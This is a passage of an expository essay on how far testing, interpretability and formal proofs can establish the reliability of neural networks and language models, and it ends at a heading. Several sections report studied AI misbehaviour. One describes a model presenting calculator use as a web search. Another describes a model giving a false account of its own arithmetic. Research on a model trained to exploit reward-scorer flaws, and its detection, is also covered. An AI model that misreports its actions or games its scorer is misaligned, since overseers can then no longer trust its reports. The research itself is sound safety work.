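Let p be the chance that a network fails on a case drawn at random from those it will meet in use. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. If it passes them all, p may be zero or merely small. To find out how large p could plausibly be, a tester looks for the value at which a clean record would have been a 1-in-20 fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

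p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to records of different lengths.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on p | Chance of a failure in the next ten cases | Failures in a billion cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | up to 26% | up to 30 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | up to 0.3% | up to 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million | up to 0.003% | up to 3,000 |

After a million clean tests, the chance of at least one failure in the next ten cases is below 3 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. This means that if the failure rate p were as high as 3 in a million, a million tests would produce at least one failure 95% of the time. The probability that p is below 3 in a million also depends on what the tester believed beforehand, but a tester who began by treating every value of p as equally likely would arrive at almost exactly the same bound. A single failure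 in the million tests would raise the bound on p to about 4.7 in a million.

The bound requires no knowledge of how the network works and is the same for nine weights as for a trillion, which is the main strength of Felten's position. Ladkin, who doubts that a million passed tests would be enough, could accept the arithmetic and still reject its assumptions.

### What the arithmetic assumes

Each test must be an independent draw. A car's camera that takes 30 pictures a second records a million pictures in a little over nine hours. But consecutive pictures are nearly identical, and a network that handles one will probably handle the next. If the drive contained only 2,000 distinct situations, the tester should divide 3 by a number closer to 2,000 than to a million.

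The tests must also match the conditions of use, with each kind of case appearing as often as it will in practice. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment. The same operating system, for instance, may fail far more often at one site than at another. They knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

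A person or program must judge whether each case is a failure. If the judge detects only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If it never detects a certain kind of failure, such as a fluent but false medical answer, the clean record provides no bound on that kind. The judge may also report failures that did not happen. If the model fails once in a million cases and an automated judge raises a false alarm once in 10,000, people will have to sort through about a hundred false alarms for each real failure.

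Finally, the model must not change. After a failure, developers usually retrain the network, which produces a different function with no record of its own. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair to ordinary software may introduce a new fault, and conclude that there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair can do. They think developers can become confident in a repair only by running the program for a long time afterwards without a failure.

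### What an average hides

Even when all four assumptions hold, p is an average over every case, and the failures may be concentrated in one small group. Suppose one case in 100,000 involves a person on a mobility scooter at night. A million tests will include about ten such cases. If the network passes all ten, the exact bound for that group is 26%, so missing one in four of these people would still be consistent with the test results. If the group makes up only one case in a million, the network could miss every member of it. The overall failure rate would then be 1 in a million, below the bound of 3 in a million, and there would be a 37% chance that the tests included nobody from the group.

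This is also a difficulty for reliabilism, because the same detector is a reliable process when we count all pedestrians and an unreliable one when we count only people on scooters. The second count is the one that matters to a person on a scooter. A tester can test a known group separately. For example, 3,000 cases of people on scooters without an error would lower the bound on the error rate for that group to 1 in 1,000. But somebody has to think of the group first, which is why Leppik wanted an explanation as well as a score.

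### Where testing runs out

A commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. This is not excessive, since Littlewood and Strigini calculate that it leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about one chance in ten of at least one such failure over 30 years. To demonstrate this rate by the rule of three, counting hours instead of tests, the system would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a single copy about 342,000 years.

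Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a stricter target in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993): a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a tester would wait 1,141,550 years on average to see one copy fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

Speeding up the tests helps in some cases. If a system makes one decision a day and a computer can test each decision in a tenth of a second, the testing time Butler and Finelli calculated falls from over a million years to 1.32 years. For one decision a month, it falls to 16 days. They doubted that this would help much in practice, since a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second and someone must still check whether each answer was right. Faster testing could help with a network that acts only in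 emergencies, if the tester can find or simulate hundreds of millions of realistic ones.

Repairing faults as they appear does not avoid the limit either, because frequent faults appear early and the rare ones that remain take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini show data from a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it emerged. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

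Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for what an observer with no relevant prior knowledge should expect after a clean run of length t₀. The chance that the system survives a further time t is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is even, but the chance of another 10,000 is only 1 in 11. An observer can expect an even chance of a billion hours without a failure only after seeing a billion such hours.

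Such reliable systems may still exist. The Bell company's telephone switches ran complex software and reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large failure in January 1990. Their operators knew this from the record of many copies in service. A widely used chatbot answers far more queries in a week than any tester could try beforehand, so a record of use can support claims of much lower failure rates than a test before release can. But by then the public has already borne the risk that the test was supposed to measure.

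### Adding evidence from before the test

An assessor who wants to claim more than the tests alone support needs other evidence. *Conservative Bayesian inference* is a cautious way to use it. An ordinary Bayesian analysis starts with a probability for every possible value of p. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, warn that the standard choices of these starting probabilities can make the result dangerously optimistic when failures are rare. They ask the assessor only for a partial statement, such as 90% confidence that p is below a certain value. They then use the worst prediction from all the complete sets of beliefs that fit that statement.

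Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any field test, that p is at most 1 in 10 million. The other 10% of the probability could lie anywhere above that. In the worst case, all of it falls on p = 1, a network that always fails, and the expected failure rate is just over 1 in 10. The network then passes a million tests, which rules out p = 1. The worst case is now that the assessor had assigned the 10% to a p of about 1.1 in a million, which is high enough to raise the expected failure rate but low enough to give the network a 32% chance of passing every test. Averaging the two possible values of p, weighted by their probabilities after the tests, gives an expected failure rate of at most 1.4 in 10 million. An assessor who began by treating every value of p as equally likely would get about 1 in a million.

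If the 90% is justified, the prior evidence has improved the figure about sevenfold. Zhao and colleagues would draw that evidence from every stage of development, including robustness proofs like those in the previous section. Littlewood and Strigini examined a common argument of this kind for conventional software, that a developer's earlier successes justify confidence in the next product. If all n earlier products met the target and the assessor began with no opinion, the chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90% after eight successes. But to establish by testing alone that each of the eight failed at most once in 10 million cases, the developer would have needed to run 30 million cases on each without a failure.

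The method still assumes independent tests, constant conditions and a frozen network, although Zhao and colleagues cite extensions that relax the last two assumptions. It makes the assessor's prior confidence explicit, so others can challenge it, but cannot supply evidence for that confidence.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Chatbot developers can also learn from running the same prompt many times, because the answer varies from run to run and a single attempt can miss harmful ones. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request.

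Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to predict what will happen at a larger scale. They measure the probability that each test prompt produces a bad answer, rather than recording whether it did, and extrapolate from the ten riskiest prompts. If we write each probability as 1 in 10^k, statistical theory suggests that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts should multiply the k of the riskiest prompt by roughly the same fraction. If the riskiest of 100 prompts produces a bad answer 1 time in a million (k = 6), and the riskiest of 1,000 does so 1 time in 10,000 (k = 4), that fraction is two thirds. The forecast is then k = 2.67, or about 1 in 460, for 10,000 prompts and k = 1.78, or about 1 in 60, for 100,000.

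The team, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, tested this on prompts that sought instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. When they forecast the riskiest of 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the prompts. They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt is very risky, because small probabilities add up over many attempts. All the prompts in a given experiment came from the same source, so the results do not show how accurate the forecasts would be if users asked for different things.

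Later methods need fewer samples to measure the small probabilities. Angell and colleagues sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They also found that innocent rewording of a prompt could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for a single prompt may not hold when the prompt is reworded.

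In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare failures in stages. They keep the prompts with the worst results, generate variations on them, keep the worst of those, and multiply the proportions kept at each stage. Three stages that each keep one prompt in ten would reach an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000. They used as few as 200 trials to estimate how often each of 12 models produces extremely long answers. But their prompts are strings of words generated from random numbers, and they present the results as a way to compare models under fixed conditions rather than as failure rates in use.

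OpenAI uses real conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. They cut off each past conversation after one of the user's messages, let the new model write the next reply, and had another model judge it. After the release, they compared the forecast rates of misbehaviour with the actual rates. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted a rise or a fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that caused trouble before, covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For that content, the usual test was right 54% of the time and the new method 92%. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according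 to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat the assumption that rates stay the same from one model to the next. Overall, the forecasts did not, partly because many rates had hardly changed. The worst forecast was for how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases in 100,000, and the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers can reduce.

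Even a perfect simulation could not reliably measure failures below a certain rate, which OpenAI puts at about 1 in 200,000 messages for these experiments. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Outside evaluators also generally cannot see the private conversations on which the best forecasts depend, as OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of older chats instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

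### The risk levels that testing can support

If the assumptions hold, the failure rate that a developer needs to rule out determines the amount of testing.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Where they could come from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Cases that people judge one by one |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | Replayed conversations and an automated judge |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | A simulation over 20 times the size of OpenAI's |
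| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | Widespread use, after release |

Before release, direct testing can support claims about error rates down to roughly 1 in 100,000, and perhaps 1 in a million with a very accurate judge. Extrapolation of the kind Jones and colleagues tested may reach two or three orders of magnitude further, but a developer should allow for the estimate being off by a factor of ten or more.

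Whether a measured failure rate is low enough depends on the harm each failure causes and the number of uses. A rate of 1 in 100,000 would be excellent for a network that helps a radiologist read 10,000 scans a year, since it implies one failure every ten years on average. In a chatbot that holds a billion conversations a day, the same rate means 10,000 failures daily, which may be tolerable if the chatbot gets a date wrong but not if it helps someone with a weapon. For Leppik's jetliner, testing before release falls short by several orders of magnitude, so the remaining confidence has to come from other sources.

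## The case for reading the network in human concepts

In the comments on the Princeton CITP post, Leppik gave his own answer to the question about jetliners and nuclear reactors, arguing that explanations help people find the limits of an algorithm. Someone who understands why it made a decision may notice when it is being used on a case it handles badly, and people need to know when not to trust the computer if safety is at stake.

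Suppose engineers examine a pedestrian detector and find that it reports a pedestrian only when it has found a pair of legs. They can predict that it will miss people on mobility scooters, in wheelchairs or behind low walls before collecting any pictures of them. A million passed tests might not reveal any of these failures, as the previous section showed. The explanation also gives testers a reason to collect pictures of these people.

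Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, added under the same post that an explanation can help separate causes from accidental correlations. A lender's network may have learned that people with low incomes and heavy debts tend to default, or that people without green socks do. If both rules fit past loans equally well, testing the network on those loans won't show which one it learned, but a person who can read the network can find out. Another commenter pointed out that once customers learn that banks favour green socks, everybody will wear them and the rule will become useless. Dietterich wanted high-stakes decisions to depend on causes because that is fairer, harder to game and more likely to work when conditions change.

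### Why "what if" questions are not enough

Felten conceded that his reruns, which change one input at a time, may not give "big-picture understanding". A lender can still use them to find the smallest change that would have led to approval. Noema's *AI Must Explain Itself* calls this method, known as counterfactual explanation, well suited to decisions where the law requires an explanation.

The objection that an output may jump between neighbouring inputs is easy to make exact. Let x be an applicant's extra income in dollars, and let a network compute

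score = ReLU(x − 500) − 2·ReLU(x − 501) + ReLU(x − 502)

The score is 0 at $500, $1,000 and $1,500, but 1 at $501 and 0 again at $502. If the lender approves scores above 0.5, an applicant who tries the three round figures will conclude that extra income makes no difference. An applicant who hears that $501 would have been enough will wrongly expect $600 to be enough too.

A patient tester could try every dollar, but a deeper network can defeat even that. Consider a layer that computes

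T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. A chain of ten such layers contains only 20 ReLUs, but its output has 512 peaks. It returns 0 at 513 evenly spaced inputs, so someone who tested only those inputs would think it always returns 0. Thirty layers would produce more than 500 million peaks. Yet a person who understands one layer can state in one sentence the big picture that Felten was willing to do without: the network repeatedly folds the range in half and stretches it back to full length.

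### Why a full record of the arithmetic explains nothing

In a talk titled *Do We Really Want Explainable AI?*, Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, imagines a law that only requires algorithms to be transparent. With every loan decision, a bank would offer the customer a file of several gigabytes listing all the arithmetic behind it. This would satisfy the law, but the customer would understand the decision no better. Lee borrows a comparison from the philosopher John Searle. If physics governs everything, one could in principle explain a war by the interactions of protons and electrons, but nobody would learn from this why the war began.

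In the slides for another lecture, *Limits of Machines, Limits of Humans* (2022), Lee defines an explanation as "a short algorithm" whose rules people have agreed to accept. A computer can take billions of steps, whereas people struggle with a few dozen. He concludes that no one can achieve explainable AI in a useful form. In *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality* (2022), he writes that no sequence of logical steps leads a network to classify an image as a stop sign, and that the process is more like intuition.

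Lee is right about the gigabytes, but his conclusion doesn't follow from them. A long calculation may carry out a short procedure, as it does in the folding network. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to find such procedures in trained networks by examining their weights and the values they compute. Researchers have to examine a particular network to find out whether it contains one.

### A network that adds by turning angles

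Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found an algorithm that can be described in human concepts in a small transformer they trained to add modulo 113. This addition works like a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which is one full turn of 113 plus 37, so the answer is 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs without giving it a method, and it learned to answer almost all the others correctly.

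Its first layer turns each number into an angle. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents the number a by the cosine and sine of the angle w·a, so that counting from 0 to 113 makes exactly k full turns. The middle layers then combine the two inputs by approximating a formula from school trigonometry, along with the matching one for the sine:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

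The last layer gives each possible answer c, from 0 to 112, a score based on

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are built into the weights, so this step is only a weighted sum. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens when c is the right answer.

A single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. For 100 + 50, the frequency k = 14 gives the right answer, 37, a score of 1 and the wrong answer 45 a score of 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores about 1.4, because the waves all peak at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere.

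The researchers could still have imposed this pattern on the numbers, so they tested it in several ways. They found that 433 of the 512 neurons (the values the network computes with ReLUs in its middle layer) closely followed formulas that use a single frequency. They also altered the network and measured its loss, which is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the network gives to the right answer. Random guessing would produce a loss of 4.73.

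| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the output | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the five frequencies before the last layer | 5.27 |

The network performed slightly better with only the parts the explanation names, and worse than random guessing without them. This is strong evidence that the explanation is right. It is also a counterexample to the claim that networks never reach their answers by a procedure people can follow.

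The network memorised its training examples early on but did poorly on new pairs until it had gone through the training data more than 9,000 times, when it suddenly improved. Using their explanation, Nanda and colleagues looked only at the five frequencies and saw that the network had been building the general method for thousands of rounds before its test score improved. A reviewer who watched only that score would not have expected the improvement. However, the researchers had to understand the finished network before they knew what to measure, and they could not predict when the improvement would come.

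A computer can verify this network without an explanation by checking all 12,769 pairs in a moment. The analysis also took a lot of manual work, and it doesn't carry over to every network trained on the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts that some networks learn a different method, nicknamed "pizza".

### Predicting a failure from the mechanism

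Leppik's argument requires an explanation that is correct when a network works and also shows where it will fail. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) provides a good example. The OpenAI team trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the most extreme models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections and is easier to trace.

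The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether a text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest *circuit*, a set of connected parts that can still do the task when every other part is frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had only nine connections. One neuron detected a quotation mark, another recorded which kind it was, and an attention layer copied the kind to the end of the text.

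Another circuit predicts whether a Python list closes with one bracket or two. A list nested inside another needs two. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the *tokens* (short pieces of text) so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. A reader can see from this description how the circuit could fail. Two opening brackets among 40 tokens produce the same average as one among 20, so the circuit should predict only one closing bracket for a long nested list. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make it predict two for a simple list.

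Gao and colleagues tried both, and the model failed as predicted. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, whose circuits nobody had read. A tester who used only short lists would have recorded a perfect score, but the researchers knew from the explanation which inputs to try and why they would cause trouble.

The team chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day each. The third, which tracks a variable's type, was only partly clear. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so companies are unlikely to build their best models this way. The team also trained sparse models to imitate ordinary ones, and could then change an ordinary model's choice of quotation mark by altering the matching part of the sparse model. They call these results preliminary. OpenAI's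 *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of even the sparse models remain unexplained. When Gao announced the work on the AI Alignment Forum (2025), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale, since a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

### Reading a model that people use

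In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried to trace the workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model. A single neuron in such a model often responds to several apparently unrelated things, so they trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons with 30 million *features*. Most of these features are inactive at any one time, and many match a recognisable concept. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, calls this imitation a "replacement model". For a given prompt, the researchers graph the features that influenced the answer and group similar ones.

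When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To test this, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features instead, and the model answered "Sacramento". In a medical example, they described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain in her upper abdomen, then asked the model to choose one other symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances. The graph passed through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model asked about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder disorder.

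These were successes, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the explanation covered only a small fraction of the mechanism. The replacement model doesn't match the original exactly, so each graph includes correction terms that nobody can interpret. The method also takes the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them, so it may not show why the model drew on one word rather than another. In a summary of the work, Anthropic said that understanding a circuit took a few hours even for a short prompt.

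Language models can now do some of that work. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group features using short descriptions of them. For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the groups included the intermediate step. They then had a model annotate 1,000 graphs and pick out interesting ones for people to examine. This saves people much of the tedious work, but it cannot recover information missing from a graph.

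Researchers may not need the replacement model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that a model's own neurons describe its workings as compactly as learned features do, and that a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire goes much further, proposing as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. A famous neuron in an early image network responded to both cats and cars, and many researchers took this as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata argues that it responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. Almost no neurons in that network's last layer were easy to interpret, but he reports that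 99–100% of last-layer neurons were in a version with a better design.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Cammarata and Hilton may be measuring different things. Someone can know what makes a neuron respond without knowing how the response affects the rest of the network, and a reviewer needs to know both.

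Two leading research groups have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In December 2025, Nanda and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate safety problems. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the team now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal, and on finding out why models misbehaved in actual incidents. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only the text may miss more.

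### Stories made up afterwards

In April 2017, members of the System Safety mailing list discussed whether it matters that an explanation can sound right and be false. Ladkin wrote in *Validating AI driven systems* (2017) that a doctor who prescribes preventive treatment because of a prediction needs a better reason than "The machine said to do it". He was less concerned about self-driving cars, because if one behaves strangely, the authorities can withdraw its licence and only the manufacturer needs to find out why.

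Martyn Thomas, a software engineer, replied in a message with the same title (2017) that it might be enough to produce an acceptable story afterwards, "true or false". He noted some evidence that human brains do this when they explain actions that began before any conscious decision, and asked why anyone should demand more certainty from a program. Ladkin (2017) answered that a good explanation should also show why the alternatives were rejected, but he agreed that the exact mechanism was secondary.

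How much it matters that an explanation matches the machine's actual reasoning depends on what the explanation is for. A doctor can check a recommended treatment against medical knowledge, and if the reasons are good, it matters little how the machine arrived at it. Safety reviewers will not see each decision, so they need to predict decisions the machine has not yet made, and a false explanation doesn't help them do that. An accurate explanation is also needed after an accident. When Ladkin suggested withdrawing a car's licence, Thomas asked whether he meant one car or every car with the same or related software. A regulator can't answer that sensibly without knowing what caused the failure.

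False stories are also easy to produce. In a talk summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, Boris Babic objected that more than one after-the-fact explanation can fit an opaque model. He imagined a court clerk who explains that a judge denied a prisoner parole because the prisoner wore an orange shirt. Lee predicts that if laws demand explanations, researchers will train one network to write them and another to tell them apart from human ones, until the explanations are so convincing that people can hardly challenge any decision.

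Chatbots already give false accounts of how they work. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph showed that one group of features had estimated that the sum was near 92, while another had used a memorised table to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and together they gave 95. The model had learned to explain addition from text that people wrote, and that explanation need not match how it had learned to add.

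The graph is also an after-the-fact explanation, but experiments can refute its predictions. The researchers found that the same "6 plus 9" feature was active when the model completed a citation for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number plus 1959 gives the year, 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead, as it should if the feature determines the last digit. Babic's orange-shirt explanation would fail such a test, because the judge would presumably refuse a prisoner in blue as well.

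An intervention can show that a part matters, but not that the explanation is complete. In the Dallas example, the graph also contained a connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. The researchers warn that some of their measurements agree with the graph by construction, so they give most weight to changes in the model's final answer. Gao and colleagues likewise say that freezing parts at their average values is an imperfect test of whether a circuit is the real mechanism. Each experiment also covers only the prompts the researchers tried.

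### What a reviewer could approve today

For a small network with a narrow task, a reviewer could approve a statement like "this network counts brackets by averaging, so do not use it on lists longer than 20 items". Tests that target the known weakness would set the limit. The network would have to be either simple enough for someone to trace every part that affects the result or sparse by design, and its maker would have to accept the extra cost.

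For a large model, a reviewer could approve a finding about a particular answer, for example that features for preeclampsia influenced the question about visual disturbances. Such findings can justify rejecting a model or investigating it further. Lindsey and colleagues examined a version of Claude that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in the program that scores its answers. One flaw was that the program gave higher scores to poems followed by a second poem about the request. Features related to these flaws were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant that the researchers examined. When they suppressed these features in one example, the probability of the extra poem fell from about 48% to 12%. Finding a hidden influence like this would give a reviewer good grounds to withhold approval, although here the researchers knew what to look for.

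Finding nothing is much weaker evidence. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that an inspection would find it one time in four. After a clean inspection, the chance is

(0.1 × 0.75) / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) ≈ 7.7%

An inspection that found 99% of such mechanisms would reduce the chance to about 0.1%. Nobody knows the true detection rate for current methods, and the share of prompts that gave satisfying insight does not measure it. Lindsey and colleagues judged that if their method found no problem, this would support only "a very modest update" towards believing a model safe. A reviewer should therefore not approve a large model just because someone has read it and found nothing wrong.

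## The case for explanations that a machine checks

People can follow only short explanations, which is one reason they understand so little of a large model by reading it, but a computer can use much longer ones. If researchers wrote an explanation of a network in a formal language, a program could use it to estimate how often the network fails, even if the explanation were as long as the network and no person could follow it. People would then judge the explanation by the accuracy of that estimate rather than by how convincing it looked.

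The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is the main advocate of this view. ARC once described its work as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, and it funded a study that literally combined the two.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has 8,320 weights and one attention layer. A computer can check all of the roughly 17 million possible inputs, so the researchers could compare the accuracy they proved with the networks' actual accuracy, which is 99.92% on average.

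An attention layer gives each input a share of attention and takes an average weighted by those shares. In these networks, raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the other inputs by about 3.4. If the inputs are 20, 12, 7 and 3, the 20 gets about 20,000 times as much attention as the 12. Even if the other three inputs are all 19, the 20 gets just over half of the attention. The network then copies the number it attends to most, so its output is nearly always the largest input.

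To turn this explanation into a proof, Gross and colleagues wrote programs that take the weights of any network with this design and return a lower bound on its accuracy. They proved that each program's bound never exceeds the network's true accuracy, so running a program on one of the 151 networks completes the proof for that network. The explanation determines which shortcuts the program can take, and the program uses the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. If the explanation doesn't fit the network, the bound is still correct but too low to be useful, so a wrong explanation can't certify a bad network.

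One shortcut works because attention takes an average. The program replaces an input such as 20, 12, 7, 3 with simpler inputs that keep the largest and the last number and contain at most one other, such as 20, 12, 12, 3 and 20, 7, 7, 3. If the network is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original. The number of cases then scales with 64³ instead of 64⁴.

| What the program does | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
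|---|---|---|
| Runs the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Tests inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also assumes the worst about numbers well below the largest | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also replaces parts of the network with simpler approximations | 2–4 million | 67.5% or less |

The researchers tried 102 such strategies and found that shorter proofs generally guaranteed less. The shortcut above shortens the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points, but the next one lowers it by another 25 points. With some approximations, the guarantee fell almost to zero. Among proofs that reduced the attention scores to a single pattern, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that fitted the pattern more closely. The guarantee therefore also measures how well the explanation matches the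 network.

That is useful because explanations are otherwise hard to compare. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) notes that two teams had published apparently valid but incompatible explanations of the same network. The paper assesses four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science, such as simplicity and accuracy, and judges compact proofs promising because they take many of these criteria into account. Jaburi had contributed to one of the proofs by Gross and colleagues, so the assessment was not entirely independent.

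### Why small errors ruin the proofs

The networks compute their attention scores by multiplying several tables of weights. Gross and colleagues could describe the product with one simple pattern and little error. When they described each table with its own pattern instead, each description had a small error, and they had to assume in the proof that these errors combined in the worst way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guaranteed accuracy useless.

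Such a gap can arise when errors partly cancel. If 10,000 errors each push a result up or down by 1 at random, their sum will typically be around 100, but a proof that has no information about their directions must allow for 10,000. As with interval arithmetic, the gap can grow with every layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't accumulate. They suggest that researchers might give up worst-case guarantees and reason about the typical case instead, as ARC does.

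### Circuits with guarantees

Other researchers still require strict proof, but of a narrower claim. A circuit is a set of parts that can do a task while the rest of the network stays frozen. Researchers usually check a circuit on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input. They then use α,β-CROWN, the competition-winning verifier, to prove that the circuit's output never differs from the full network's by more than a set tolerance.

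The proof covers every input in a small region around each of several chosen images, with the frozen parts set to zero. A separate guarantee covers only the images themselves, but holds for any values the frozen parts could have on inputs in such a region. This second guarantee addresses the objection that zero is an arbitrary choice.

On four image tasks, between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. All the proved circuits did, by construction, and they were slightly larger, with an average of about 16 neurons instead of 13 for handwritten digits. Finding a proved circuit took about ten minutes, compared with a third of a second for a sampled one.

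Hadad and colleagues can also guarantee that a circuit has no unnecessary parts. A search that removes one part at a time can leave some in. Suppose one part of a circuit gives the right answer and two others cancel each other out. Removing either of the two makes the answer wrong, so the search may keep all three when one would do. They prove that this can't happen if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, and they give conditions under which that holds.

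The verifier proves only that the circuit imitates the network near certain images. If the network misclassifies a stop sign, a faithful circuit misclassifies it too. The method is also limited to networks small enough for a verifier to handle.

### Estimating the chance of catastrophe

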